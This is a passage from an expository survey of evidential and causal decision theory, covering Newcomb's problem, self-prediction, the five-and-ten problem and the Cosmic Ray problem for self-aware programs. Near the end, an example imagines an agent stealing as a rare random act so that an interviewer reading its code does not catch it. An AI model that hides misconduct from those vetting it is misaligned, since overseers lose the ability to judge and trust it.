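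Neal treats large departures from R as spoiling the problem, but his condition is stricter than the dispute requires. In his most extreme example, the forecast has a 0.769 probability of being right if the person takes one box and 0.287 if they take both. The probability that the million is there is then 0.769 given one box and 0.713 given both, so under EDT the expected value of one-boxing is still about $55,000 higher.

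The disagreement disappears only if the agent knows enough to make its act uninformative, and an EDT agent may know enough just by knowing its own rule. Suppose the 150 one-boxers in the table follow EDT and the 850 two-boxers follow CDT. Before it acts, an EDT agent that knows its rule but not its category has a probability of 110/150 of being in B and about 0.77 of finding the million. If EDT agents in both categories are equally likely to take the wrong number of boxes, the act doesn't change these probabilities. One box is worth about $770,000 and both boxes about $771,000, so the agent takes both. The other EDT agents do the same, so the predictor's frequencies are out of date.

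Neal replies to similar reasoning by Eells that it works only if every participant is perfectly rational, which would make the problem trivial. But in this calculation most of the population follows a different rule, and the agent only has to know its own. Neal's scenario therefore works well for a person who is unsure what kind of reasoner they are. To create a conflict for an EDT agent that knows its rule, the predictor needs information that the agent lacks and that bears on how people with that rule will act.

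### One forecast for everyone

In Neal's simpler, "impersonal" version, the predictor makes the same forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. If most of them would take one box, everyone's opaque box contains the million. If most would take both, everyone's opaque box is empty. A participant knows that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and considers these equally likely. If the participant is typical, taking one box is evidence for the higher figure:

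P(80% take one box | participant takes one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, one box is worth $800,000 and both boxes $201,000. Yet the actual winnings are as follows:

| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of people take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 20% of people take one box | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers expect to be poor, but they always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. Neal concludes that one-boxers can't cite their winnings to defend their choice here.

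They could try pooling the two cases. With one population of each kind and a thousand people in each, 800 of the 1,000 one-boxers would win the million, compared with 200 of the 1,000 two-boxers. The averages would be $800,000 and $201,000, as EDT calculates. But each participant belongs to only one population, and within each population the two-boxers are richer. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. EDT still recommends one-boxing, but without the evidence from real bank balances that makes the recommendation attractive in the standard problem.

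### Whether the concrete cases favour two boxes

Neal thinks that anyone who pictures these cases clearly will take both boxes. He starts from the judgement that a person with the smoking lesion should smoke, and asks readers to keep that judgement when the lesion affects people's decision rules instead of their desires. He then moves to the impersonal version and finally to individual forecasts. In each case, a common cause connects the act with the bad outcome, but the act does not cause that outcome.

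The lesion is easy to picture because it is either present or absent, but in a realistic Newcomb problem the connections between your choice and the forecast could be almost anything. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that you would take both boxes if you knew exactly what the connections were, whatever they turned out to be, so you should also take both without knowing. He suspects that some people take one box because uncertainty about the causes leads them into what Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking".

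An evidentialist will reject the step from known connections to unknown ones. The agent's choice is evidence about the box only until the agent learns how the predictor has classified it, after which EDT recommends taking both boxes. Ahmed, in a passage that Neal quotes, says that choosing before learning this and choosing after are different problems, and that assuming the difference doesn't matter begs the question against EDT. Neal is using dominance reasoning, with possible sets of causes as the columns of the table, and evidentialists already deny that causal independence is enough to justify it. The realistic details make it easier to believe in the predictor, but they don't settle this disagreement.

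Neal also argues that EDT mishandles information. He says that where the lesion affects people's decision rules, an EDT agent would pay to find out whether it has the lesion and then smoke regardless of the result. With the payoffs used earlier, whether it would pay depends on what asking reveals about the agent, as it did for the robots that could pay to learn their type. If only 20% of people who ask have the lesion, asking and then smoking is worth −10 minus the fee, which beats the −20 from abstaining if the fee is below 10. If half of them have it, asking is worth at most −40, and an EDT agent would decline even a free test. Causal theorists will find both responses strange, but evidentialists already accept that learning a fact can be bad news.

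### Simulating the agent

A predictor that sorts people into categories can't easily be nearly perfect, because it relies on how similar people chose in the past, and nobody else's brain is exactly like the agent's. A choice may depend on whether a memory surfaces, or on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that a predictor that was right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate the agent's thoughts and surroundings in detail. This is far beyond present technology. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, though an imperfect one might be good enough.

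Neal assumes that such a detailed simulation would be conscious. An agent facing the boxes therefore couldn't tell whether it was the real person or the simulation. If it is the real person, leaving the second box costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, its choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box. Suppose it considers these equally likely and wants the real person to get the money in either case. Under CDT,

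U(one box) − U(both) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

so CDT recommends taking one box. EDT does too, with an advantage of $999,000 × R. The agent doesn't even need to think it has an equal chance of being the simulation. CDT recommends one box as long as that probability is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The agent's motives matter more. A simulation that cared only about its own fate would gain nothing from either act, so under CDT the agent should then take both boxes in case it was real. Neal finds it bizarre that a being whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's would be indifferent to that person's fate.

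The theories agree because a simulation's act influences what is in the opaque box, whereas the agent's act in Newcomb's problem does not. Neal accepts that one might exclude the simulation case for this reason, but says that a Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor is then impossible.

An evidentialist can question whether high accuracy requires simulation. If a philosopher has defended two-boxing for forty years, her friends could forecast her choice almost perfectly. But she also knows her record, so she would learn little from her choice about what is in the box, and EDT would probably agree with CDT. The example therefore falls short of a near-perfect Newcomb problem, and it shows that the difficulty in constructing one is finding highly reliable evidence that the agent lacks.

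Neal points out that a predictor could make an exact copy of an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer, and could predict its choice perfectly if its surroundings were artificial too. He sets this case aside because the standard problem is about how people should choose.

He also discusses an "insurance" variant of Newcomb's problem, taken from Ahmed, in which the agent makes a sequence of decisions. He claims no ordinary method of prediction could produce it. A predictor that simulated thoughts could, and a CDT agent's preferences might then be unstable. But he thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. An evidentialist could grant that the insurance case will never occur and still use it against CDT, because a decision theory also has to apply to agents who believe they are in unusual situations. The practical impossibility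 would matter if it also prevented a rational agent from having the beliefs the case requires.

### An agent that defies its forecast

Some forecasts can't be right however much the predictor knows. Suppose the predictor announces its forecast before the agent acts. Let r(f) be what the agent does on hearing forecast f. The forecast is correct only if

r(f) = f

A contrary agent does the opposite of whatever forecast it hears, so r(one box) = both and r(both) = one box, and neither forecast satisfies the equation. Both forecasts satisfy it if the agent always does what it hears. An agent that doesn't hear the forecast can't vary its act with it, so exactly one forecast will be correct.

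The opaque box therefore avoids the difficulty by hiding both the forecast and its result. A transparent box would reveal them, and Viger and colleagues observe that a "defier" who could look inside before choosing would always prove the predictor wrong.

But a clever enough agent might work out the forecast without being told. Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that this makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle. He imagined a predictor with all the relevant facts, laws and computing power, and an agent with the same resources whose main aim is to avoid being predicted. The agent repeats the predictor's calculation, learns the forecast and does something else.

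David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed the predictor and the agent could both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the agent will do, including the result of the agent's attempt to repeat the predictor's calculation. The agent has to repeat all of this. The time each needs therefore depends on how much calculating the other does. For any given agent, there may be a predictor with enough time to forecast what it will do, and for any given predictor, there may be an agent with enough time to outwit it. It doesn't follow that a predictor and an agent could *both* have enough time when they face each other.

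The agent in Newcomb's problem wants money and has no wish to prove the predictor wrong. An EDT agent that infers from its own decision that the predictor forecast one-boxing, as in the argument from four assumptions, still takes one box. Wolpert and Benford cite a proof that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task, but that task need not be forecasting how many boxes someone takes.

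An agent can also make itself harder to predict by tossing a coin. Nozick prevented this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal considers the rule unmotivated, but his own example shows why randomising matters. Half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on a 0.8 probability of taking one box can infer that the million is in the opaque box, however the randomising comes out, and so under EDT should take both boxes.

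### Two factorisations of one probability

Symbols make it easier to assess Wolpert and Benford's claim that the two standard answers presuppose different Bayes nets, and so different games. Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's forecast. We can write the probability of any combination of the two as a product in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations are true of any two variables, provided the conditional probabilities are defined. The games differ in which factors each player controls. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and the agent chooses P(y). With an accurate predictor, the agent does best by making one-boxing certain. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes P(g), and the agent chooses a probability h(y) for each act that is the same whatever the forecast, so that P(y | g) = h(y). The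 agent's expected payoff is

1,000,000 × P(g = one box) + 1,000 × h(both)

which is highest when two-boxing is certain.

Wolpert and Benford prove that the agent can't generally play both games at once. Suppose the forecast is right with probability a, and the agent takes one box with a probability z that is neither 0 nor 1. If the choice is independent of the forecast, the odds of one-boxing must be the same after either forecast:

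az / [(1 − a)(1 − z)] = (1 − a)z / [a(1 − z)]

This simplifies to a² = (1 − a)², so a must be 1/2. If the predictor has any skill, an undecided agent's choice is probabilistically dependent on the forecast. An agent certain of its choice is an exception, because a certain choice is independent of everything.

This proof does not show a contradiction in Newcomb's problem, because the problem requires only that the choice have no influence on the forecast, not that the two be probabilistically independent. A common cause can still correlate them, as in the lesion story.

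Wolpert and Benford say that the problem "is not properly posed" until the game is specified. But the usual story already specifies it by including a skilled predictor. As Neal points out in reply, an interpretation on which choice and forecast are independent removes the problem's defining feature.

Wolpert and Benford deliberately leave causation out of their analysis, and count it as an advantage that the analysis would be the same if the predictor made its "forecast" after watching the choice. But if the predictor fills the box after seeing the agent take only that box, the choice causes the box to be filled, and CDT recommends one-boxing instead of two-boxing. Because their analysis treats the two cases as the same, it can't represent whether the choice affects the box's contents, which is what CDT's advice depends on.

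### A decision that begins before the interview

Viger and colleagues try to derive one-boxing from causal considerations. They assume the predictor's success is no accident, so something about the player before the interview must lead to both the forecast and the choice. They add that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions cohere over time. On their view, a decision is an extended process, like a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit it badly, because nobody can perform the two halves of a swing separately. Likewise, a player who wants the million must already be disposed at the interview to take one box, and must then take only that box.

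Viger and colleagues therefore deny that a one-boxer who won the million would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. She would have chosen differently, they say, only if her earlier state of mind had been different, and Cassandra would then have noticed and left the box empty. Lewis would instead imagine the same past, with a tiny miracle just before the choice. They object that the miracle would make her act inconsistently with her own psychology, and therefore irrationally. It would also make Cassandra wrong, unless it changed the forecast too, in which case the box would be empty.

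They agree with two-boxers that a friend who takes the player's place at the last minute, without an interview, should take both boxes, since Cassandra's forecast wasn't about the friend's choice. EDT gives the same advice if the friend's choice is no evidence of what the player would have done.

However, coherence over time doesn't favour either act, because a lifelong follower of CDT who takes both boxes is as coherent as a lifelong one-boxer. Causal theorists can also agree that someone would benefit from becoming a one-boxer before the interview, because that would influence the forecast. They deny that this gives someone who first thinks about the problem afterwards a reason to take only one box. The golfer's plan to stop early affects the swing before the club reaches the ball, but a change of mind in front of the boxes can't affect an interview that is already over. Neal objects that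 the view conflicts with the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a question and reach a new conclusion.

A player might convince herself that she will take one box, infer that the million must be there, and then change her mind and take both. Viger and colleagues reply that she would have shown signs of this at the interview, so Cassandra would usually have foreseen it. If so, the player should expect an empty box when she reaches for both. EDT uses this same consideration, which holds whether or not her past and present states of mind form a single decision.

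## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own options

An agent that knows itself well may be able to forecast its choice as well as any predictor. This is a problem for EDT, because the definition of P(S | A) divides by P(A), which is zero if the agent is certain that it won't perform A. EDT then has no value for A to compare with the values of the other options.

The student who valued studying at 0.1 and not studying at −0.6 can conclude that she will study, if she knows that she follows EDT and can calculate these values. But once she is certain that she will study, the probability that she doesn't is zero, so the −0.6 she used to reach this conclusion is no longer defined. CDT avoids the problem because the weights in Lewis's formula are not conditional on the act.

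For the student, this is partly a matter of timing, because she becomes certain only after doing the sum. An ideal agent has no such delay. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal agent that knows its own source code should already know what it will do. Under EDT, then, either the agent knows too little about itself to predict its act, or it can't evaluate the alternatives. This difficulty differs from Maitzen and Wilson's second regress, which was supposed to prevent deliberation from starting, because it arises when deliberation succeeds.

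An agent's certainty about what it will do can also be self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an EDT agent that has to choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that it will take the $1. In their example, it takes the $1 because it can't evaluate taking the $100. This assumes that the agent ignores acts it can't evaluate, because Jeffrey's formula alone doesn't rank the two options. An agent that ignores such acts will do whatever it is certain of doing.

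One way to avoid the zeros is to deny that a deliberating agent has any probabilities for its options. Wolfgang Spohn took this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi later defended it under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, other people may have probabilities for what you will choose, and so may you before and after you deliberate, but you can't rationally have them while you are making up your mind.

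### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn's betting argument starts from the idea that the odds at which a person will bet on something reveal their probability for it. Suppose a diner values red wine at $10 and white wine at $8, and can bet that they will order white. One bet costs $1 and pays $2, and another costs $97 and pays $100.

| | Net winnings | Value of betting and ordering white | Price divided by prize |
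|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $1 | $9 | 0.5 |
| Second bet | $3 | $11 | 0.97 |

Red wine without a bet is worth $10, so the diner refuses the first bet and accepts the second. A bet is normally worth taking only if the probability of winning exceeds its price divided by its prize. Refusing the first bet therefore suggests a probability of at most 0.5 for white, while accepting the second suggests at least 0.97. No single probability is consistent with both choices, because the diner's betting depends only on the net winnings.

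In his version of the argument, Levi shows that if an agent prefers one option to another, its only fair betting rates are 1 for the preferred option and 0 for the other. If probabilities are betting rates, an agent that has probabilities for its options must give the other option probability 0, so EDT again can't evaluate it.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. The bet changes the probability it was meant to measure. The same happens to the diner, who orders white only because of the second bet. Hájek adds that deliberation plays no part in the argument, so the argument would also rule out probabilities for what you will choose next week, which defenders of the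 thesis allow. Liu and Price reach a similar conclusion in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018). They think the thesis is true if betting behaviour defines probability, but false if that definition is trivially extended.

Spohn also argued that probabilities for acts have no use, because an agent chooses the act it likes best, however likely it is to perform that act. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), examines both arguments and suggests that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that Rabinowicz has overstated the thesis. Levi says that, without further assumptions, he and Spohn claim only that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation, not that they are incoherent.

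### How much EDT needs

Hájek answers that these probabilities do have a use in Jeffrey's theory, because the definition of P(S | A) divides by P(A). But the size of P(A) doesn't affect what EDT recommends, as long as it is above zero and the conditional probabilities stay the same. Suppose the student gives studying a probability of p. Since she is 90% confident of passing if she studies, the probability that she studies and passes is 0.9p, and dividing by p gives 0.9 for any p above zero.

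Even this requirement disappears if we treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek himself prefers. The definition then becomes a rule for multiplying:

P(S & A) = P(S | A) × P(A)

If P(A) is zero, both sides are zero for any value of P(S | A), so the student can be certain that she will study and still think she would have a 20% chance of passing if she didn't. She can also have these conditional probabilities without assigning any probability to studying. EDT is therefore compatible with Levi's thesis, which forbids only unconditional probabilities for options.

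The thesis may in fact cause more trouble for CDT. Suppose Tereza, in Death in Damascus, has probability f of fleeing to Aleppo. Death is right 99% of the time, so the probability that he is in Aleppo is

0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f

CDT recommends staying if this is above 0.45 and fleeing if it is below. If Tereza has no probability for fleeing, she can conclude only that the figure is between 0.01 and 0.99, so CDT doesn't recommend either option. EDT still makes a recommendation, because it uses only the 0.99 and the 0.01. Hájek makes the general point that an agent without probabilities for its acts can't have probabilities for the dependency hypotheses in Lewis's formula if those hypotheses are correlated with its act. In Newcomb's problem, CDT can still recommend two-boxing without these probabilities, because two-boxing is dominant.

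Treating conditional probabilities as basic also has a drawback. When P(A) is zero, the multiplication rule allows the student to give herself either a 20% or a 95% chance of passing without work, so something else has to determine the figure. In her case, she can use the results of students who didn't work. For an act that nobody has tried, the agent has to rely on its ideas about how the world works, and causal theorists will suspect that causal beliefs are then determining the probability.

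### Levi's argument that choice would be empty

Levi has another argument, which doesn't depend on betting. It turns the dilemma into an objection to self-prediction. In Hájek's reconstruction, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Principles of rational choice sometimes do some work, by ruling out options that are available to the agent.
2. An option is available only if the agent's beliefs leave open that it will choose it.
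3. A rational agent that has probabilities for its options must be certain that it will choose rationally.
4. It is therefore certain that it won't choose any option that the principles rule out.
5. By step 2, those options are not available.
6. So the principles never rule out an available option, which contradicts step 1.

Levi concludes that a deliberating agent should not have probabilities for its options.

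Hájek doubts several of these steps, with different consequences for EDT. He denies step 3 because rational agents' evidence about their own reliability is rarely conclusive. If the agent thinks it might choose irrationally, every option keeps a positive probability and EDT's formula works. But P(S | A) may then describe what happens when the agent's reasoning has failed, which is not what a sensible agent wants to know about A.

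He also rejects the move from step 3 to step 4. An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which act is rational, and it deliberates to find out. This describes people well, and it is enough for EDT while they are still deliberating. If Levi replies that an ideal agent sees the answer at once, Hájek says that such an agent has nothing to deliberate about, so rationality crowds out deliberation. Hájek's response doesn't help EDT with ideal agents, which are certain of their acts from the start.

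Finally, Hájek thinks step 2 misuses the word "available", because someone who is certain to order red wine can still order white. This seems right, but the probability of ordering white is zero, so an evidentialist who gives this answer must treat conditional probabilities as basic.

Hájek has further reasons for rejecting the thesis. A diner can surely judge, while still choosing, that they are more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port. The thesis would also rule out probabilities for things other than your own options. If you believe your twin will choose as you do, you couldn't have a probability for your twin's choice while making your own. Similarly, the player in Newcomb's problem would have no exact probability that the million is in the box.

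*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a weaker claim than Levi's, that if an agent is free to choose, its act can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent doesn't randomise. This would remove some of EDT's zeros, but it would still allow plenty of cases like the student's, in which the act is easy to predict.

### What remains of the denial

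Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, try to find what is right in the thesis. Their title plays on Hájek's name for it, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences" (credences are subjective probabilities). They first argue that gaps in an agent's probabilities are harmless. Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something relevant, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that time, it would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet. On their view, a deliberating agent is in a similar position, because it is updating its beliefs about what it will do.

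That doesn't explain why deliberation should be special, so Liu and Price turn to the philosopher Richard Moran. If you wonder whether you believe that it will rain, you normally look at the sky, not into your own mind. Moran calls this transparency and thinks it applies to action too. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks at breakfast whether the guest will have toast, and then whether the guest expects to order toast today. If the second question were about tomorrow, the guest could answer it with a forecast. Because it is about today, it only repeats the first question, and the guest answers both by deciding.

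A phone that knew the guest's habits could still predict the order. Liu and Price reply that the phone isn't responsible for the decision and so isn't part of the agent. They accept that someone could count the guest and phone as one "extended agent", which would make the thesis false. They think much of the dispute is about what words such as "agent", "credence" and "deliberation" mean.

On their reading, even James Joyce, who rejected Levi's thesis in 2002, agrees with its core. Joyce treats half-formed intentions as self-justifying beliefs about what the agent will do, which it revises as it deliberates. Hájek cites him for the view that an agent's own will provides evidence that overrides what onlookers know from its past behaviour. But Joyce also wrote that reasoning from "I am likely (unlikely) to A" to "I should A" is always fallacious.

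*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer with an implanted chip that lets neuroscientists control the volunteer's thoughts. The neuroscientists announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, so the volunteer predicts doing so. The paper uses the case to show that predicting and deciding are distinct. Like a prediction, a decision gives people a view of their future, but that view is based on reasons for acting rather than evidence about what is likely.

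In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova accepts many of Hájek's criticisms but says that he overlooks the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it. She takes the view to be about whether deliberating agents can rationally take account of evidence about what they are likely to do, whereas Hájek takes it to be about whether they can have probabilities for their own options at all.

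Defenders of EDT can easily accept a thesis of this more modest kind. EDT evaluates each act by what the agent should expect on the supposition that she performs it, and never counts the fact that she is likely to do something as a reason for doing it. Price has in mind Ramsey's stronger thesis that, for the person choosing, a present choice is never evidence about the past. Transparency doesn't establish this, because a player can make up her mind by looking outward at the boxes and their history, where she will notice that the predictor has usually been right about people who choose as she is about to.

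### What kind of proposition an option is

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows that EDT's advice can depend on how an option is described. Suppose you find a bush whose berries are blueberries, but you don't know this and suspect that they are poisonous. If one of your options is described as "eat a blueberry", the probability of being poisoned given that option is almost zero, and EDT recommends eating one. The option should be described as "eat a berry from this bush", because that is all you know about the berry you would be eating.

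Even ordinary descriptions can contain too much. Schwarz's example is raising your arms, which you can't do if you are paralysed. Suppose you give paralysis a probability of 1% and a utility of −1,000, raising your arms costs you 1 in effort, and you are otherwise equally likely to raise them or not. If you raise your arms, you are not paralysed, so

V(raise) = −1

If you don't, the probability that you are paralysed rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.495), or about 2%, so

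V(don't raise) ≈ −20

Under EDT, you should then raise your arms to get the good news that you can. Schwarz points out that CDT has the same problem if we evaluate the act by supposing that your arms go up, since that supposition also rules out paralysis.

If the options are *deciding* to raise your arms and *deciding* not to, the problem goes away, provided that paralysis doesn't affect your decision. The probability of paralysis is then 1% whichever you decide. Deciding to raise your arms is worth about −11 and deciding not to is worth −10, so you decide not to. The same change of options also solved the problem for EDT in the case where the lesion only made people slip more often.

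Schwarz thinks this is nearly right, but ordinary descriptions of decisions also fail. An experienced marksman can hold a rifle in thousands of slightly different ways and adjusts his posture to the wind. Each of these ways must count as a different option, yet he couldn't describe them, and he could be wrong about exactly what he has decided. Schwarz therefore proposes to represent each option by a new proposition that doesn't describe anything. He compares it to a label for a robot's motor command. The robot doesn't need to know what the command physically is. It learns from experience that, given the label, it moves left 80% of the time and stays where it is 20% of the time, and it revises these figures if the floor becomes slippery.

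This suits EDT because the probabilities conditional on an option's label contain everything the agent needs to know about that option. But if the robot can work out which label its program will select, the other labels still have probability zero, so the probabilities conditional on them are undefined.

### Programs that know their own code

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein raise the problem for software by asking what it would mean to identify the best act for a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will perform exactly one act. An accurate enough description of the environment, which includes the program, gives every other act a probability of zero, so EDT can't identify the best act. Treating conditional probabilities as basic helps less here than it did for the student. Supposing that a program with this code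 returns something this code doesn't return is a contradiction, and in the usual theories of basic conditional probability, everything has a probability of 1 given a contradiction.

A designer might hope to avoid probabilities by having the program prove what each act leads to. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this can fail. A program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. The environment is another program, which pays whatever the agent takes. The agent knows both programs and searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

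"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y"

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none.

The explanation depends on two facts about logic. The first is that a conditional of the kind used in these proofs is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, whatever the environment would have paid. The second is Löb's theorem, by which a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

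Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent will then find a proof in which x is greater than y, so it will take the $5.
3. The environment will pay $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent will not take the $10, which makes the second half of P true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
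6. The agent's proof system can go through steps 1 to 5 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. Its conditional about the $10 is true because it takes the $5, and it takes the $5 because it has proved the conditional. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". More thinking doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

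The five-and-ten problem is not quite a counterexample to EDT, because conditional probabilities behave differently from the conditionals that the agent proves. If an agent knows that the environment pays whatever amount the agent takes, and gives taking the $10 any positive probability, then the probability of getting $10 given that act is 1. EDT therefore recommends taking the $10. When the act has probability zero, EDT leaves its value undefined, whereas the proof-searching agent can prove any value for it. The problem shows what can go wrong if we use such conditionals to supply the values that EDT leaves undefined.

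Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one that gives a value to each act. In the simple environment it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each note is worth its face value. But if someone rewrites the environment so that it behaves the same way but is harder to analyse, the shortest proof will be spurious.

People rarely have this trouble. Someone who knows that they will take the $10 may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. This belief is harmless because it only makes the worse act look worse. A program that is settled on the $5 can have equally absurd beliefs about taking the $10, and these keep it from switching to the better act.

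### The Cosmic Ray problem

No real computer is perfectly reliable, so a program might allow for hardware failure by giving every act a small positive probability. EDT then defines a value for every act, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that these values may be wrong. Suppose an agent would take the best act only if a cosmic ray had damaged its hardware. Given that act, the agent should expect to be damaged and to need an expensive repair. The probabilities reflect what would cause the agent to perform the act, although the agent is trying to work out the act's consequences.

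Yudkowsky and Soares make this into a decision problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, and if it learns that this has happened, it has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $1 unless a ray strikes. Given that it takes the $100, a ray must have struck, so taking the $100 is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. Taking the $1 is worth $1, so under EDT the agent takes the $1.

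This agent believes nothing false, unlike the EDT agents who were misled about the smoking lesion. It takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, and it then loses $900, just as it expected. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with a CDT agent. If you tell that agent that it takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, it takes the $100 even without a ray, which makes your statement false.

The result depends on how confident the agent is at the start. Let r be the chance of a ray and q the chance that the agent would take the $100 if no ray struck. Then

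P(ray | takes $100) = r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q]

If r is one in a million, the values are approximately as follows:

| Chance of taking the $100 without a ray | Value of taking $1 | Value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | −400 |
| 10 in a million | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | −999 | 100 |

Taking the $100 becomes better once q is about nine times r. An EDT agent that comes to the problem undecided therefore takes the $100 and has good reason to keep taking it. It goes wrong only if it is already almost certain that it will take the $1, perhaps because it has done so many times before. An evidentialist can ask how a sensible agent would have come to take the $1 so often. A critic can answer that a good decision rule should get the agent out of this near-certainty however it arose, and EDT keeps the agent in it.

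Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't help, because both acts pass it. If the agent supposes that it has decided on the $1, taking the $1 is worth 1 and taking the $100 is worth −900. If it supposes that it has decided on the $100, taking the $100 is worth 100 and taking the $1 is worth −999.

Treating the options as decisions works better. If rays strike only after the agent has decided, deciding on the $100 is no evidence of a ray, so that decision is worth about 100 and deciding on the $1 is worth about 1. The difficulty returns if the ray changes the decision itself, because deciding on the $100 is then a symptom of damage. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, which would exclude this version, but someone designing a machine may not be able to rely on that restriction.

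### Acting at random on purpose

A designer can instead make the agent perform each act with some small probability, a method called epsilon-exploration. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that makes an agent do something else if it is too sure of what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, a similar rule makes a proof-searching agent take the $10 if it proves that it won't, which lets it avoid the spurious proof.

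Exploration also solves the Cosmic Ray problem if it is frequent enough. An agent that takes the $100 at random one time in a thousand will nearly always find that no ray has struck and that it has no check-up to pay for. It then values taking the $100 at about $99 and starts doing so deliberately. Random exploration helps because it is a harmless cause of unusual acts. If hardware faults were the only cause, every unusual act would look disastrous.

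But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken reliably. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. An agent that steals only as a rare random act may still get the job and keep what it steals, since the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see this and reject the agent.

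Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor can foresee the agent's decisions but not its random acts. Suppose an EDT agent plays many times, usually takes one box, and occasionally takes both at random. The predictor is right about its decisions 99% of the time. When the agent takes both boxes, the million is still there 99% of the time, because the predictor was expecting one box. The agent's experience therefore gives it these values:

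V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both) = 990,000 + 1,000 = 991,000

So the agent begins to take both boxes deliberately. The predictor notices and usually leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then finds that randomly taking only the opaque box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so it keeps deliberately taking both. Its probabilities are accurate at every stage, but its winnings fall from about $990,000 a game to about $11,000.

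Random acts removed the usual objection to EDT in the smoking lesion, but in Newcomb's problem they deprive EDT agents of the winnings that one-boxers cite in EDT's favour. To keep those winnings, an evidentialist must either suppose that the predictor also foresees the random acts, or distinguish deciding to take both boxes from taking both at random. An agent that makes this distinction needs evidence about what happens when it decides to take both boxes, which its random acts can't provide.

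## Testing whether a decision rule fits a problem

An agent that changes how it plays Newcomb's problem also changes the frequencies it learns from, and agents in the smoking lesion do the same when they act on the statistics. In 2026 Demski proposed a general way to check for this. We put the decision rule into the problem, work out what happens, and compare the result with what the agent was told.

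### Decision-points and decision problems

Demski separates two things that philosophers both call a decision problem. A *decision-point* is a state of belief and preference, s, together with a set of available acts, A. A decision rule d takes a decision-point and returns one of the acts:

d(s, A) = a

For EDT, s contains only probabilities and utilities. CDT also needs information about causes. The beliefs in s must obey the laws of probability, but they need not be true. The smoking lesion meets this standard, since an agent can consistently give cancer a probability of 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it abstains.

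A *decision problem*, in Demski's sense, is a function that takes a whole decision rule as its input. It can consult the rule by presenting a decision-point and seeing which act comes back, and it can do this more than once. It then returns a world w, which is a record of everything that happened, and a utility u:

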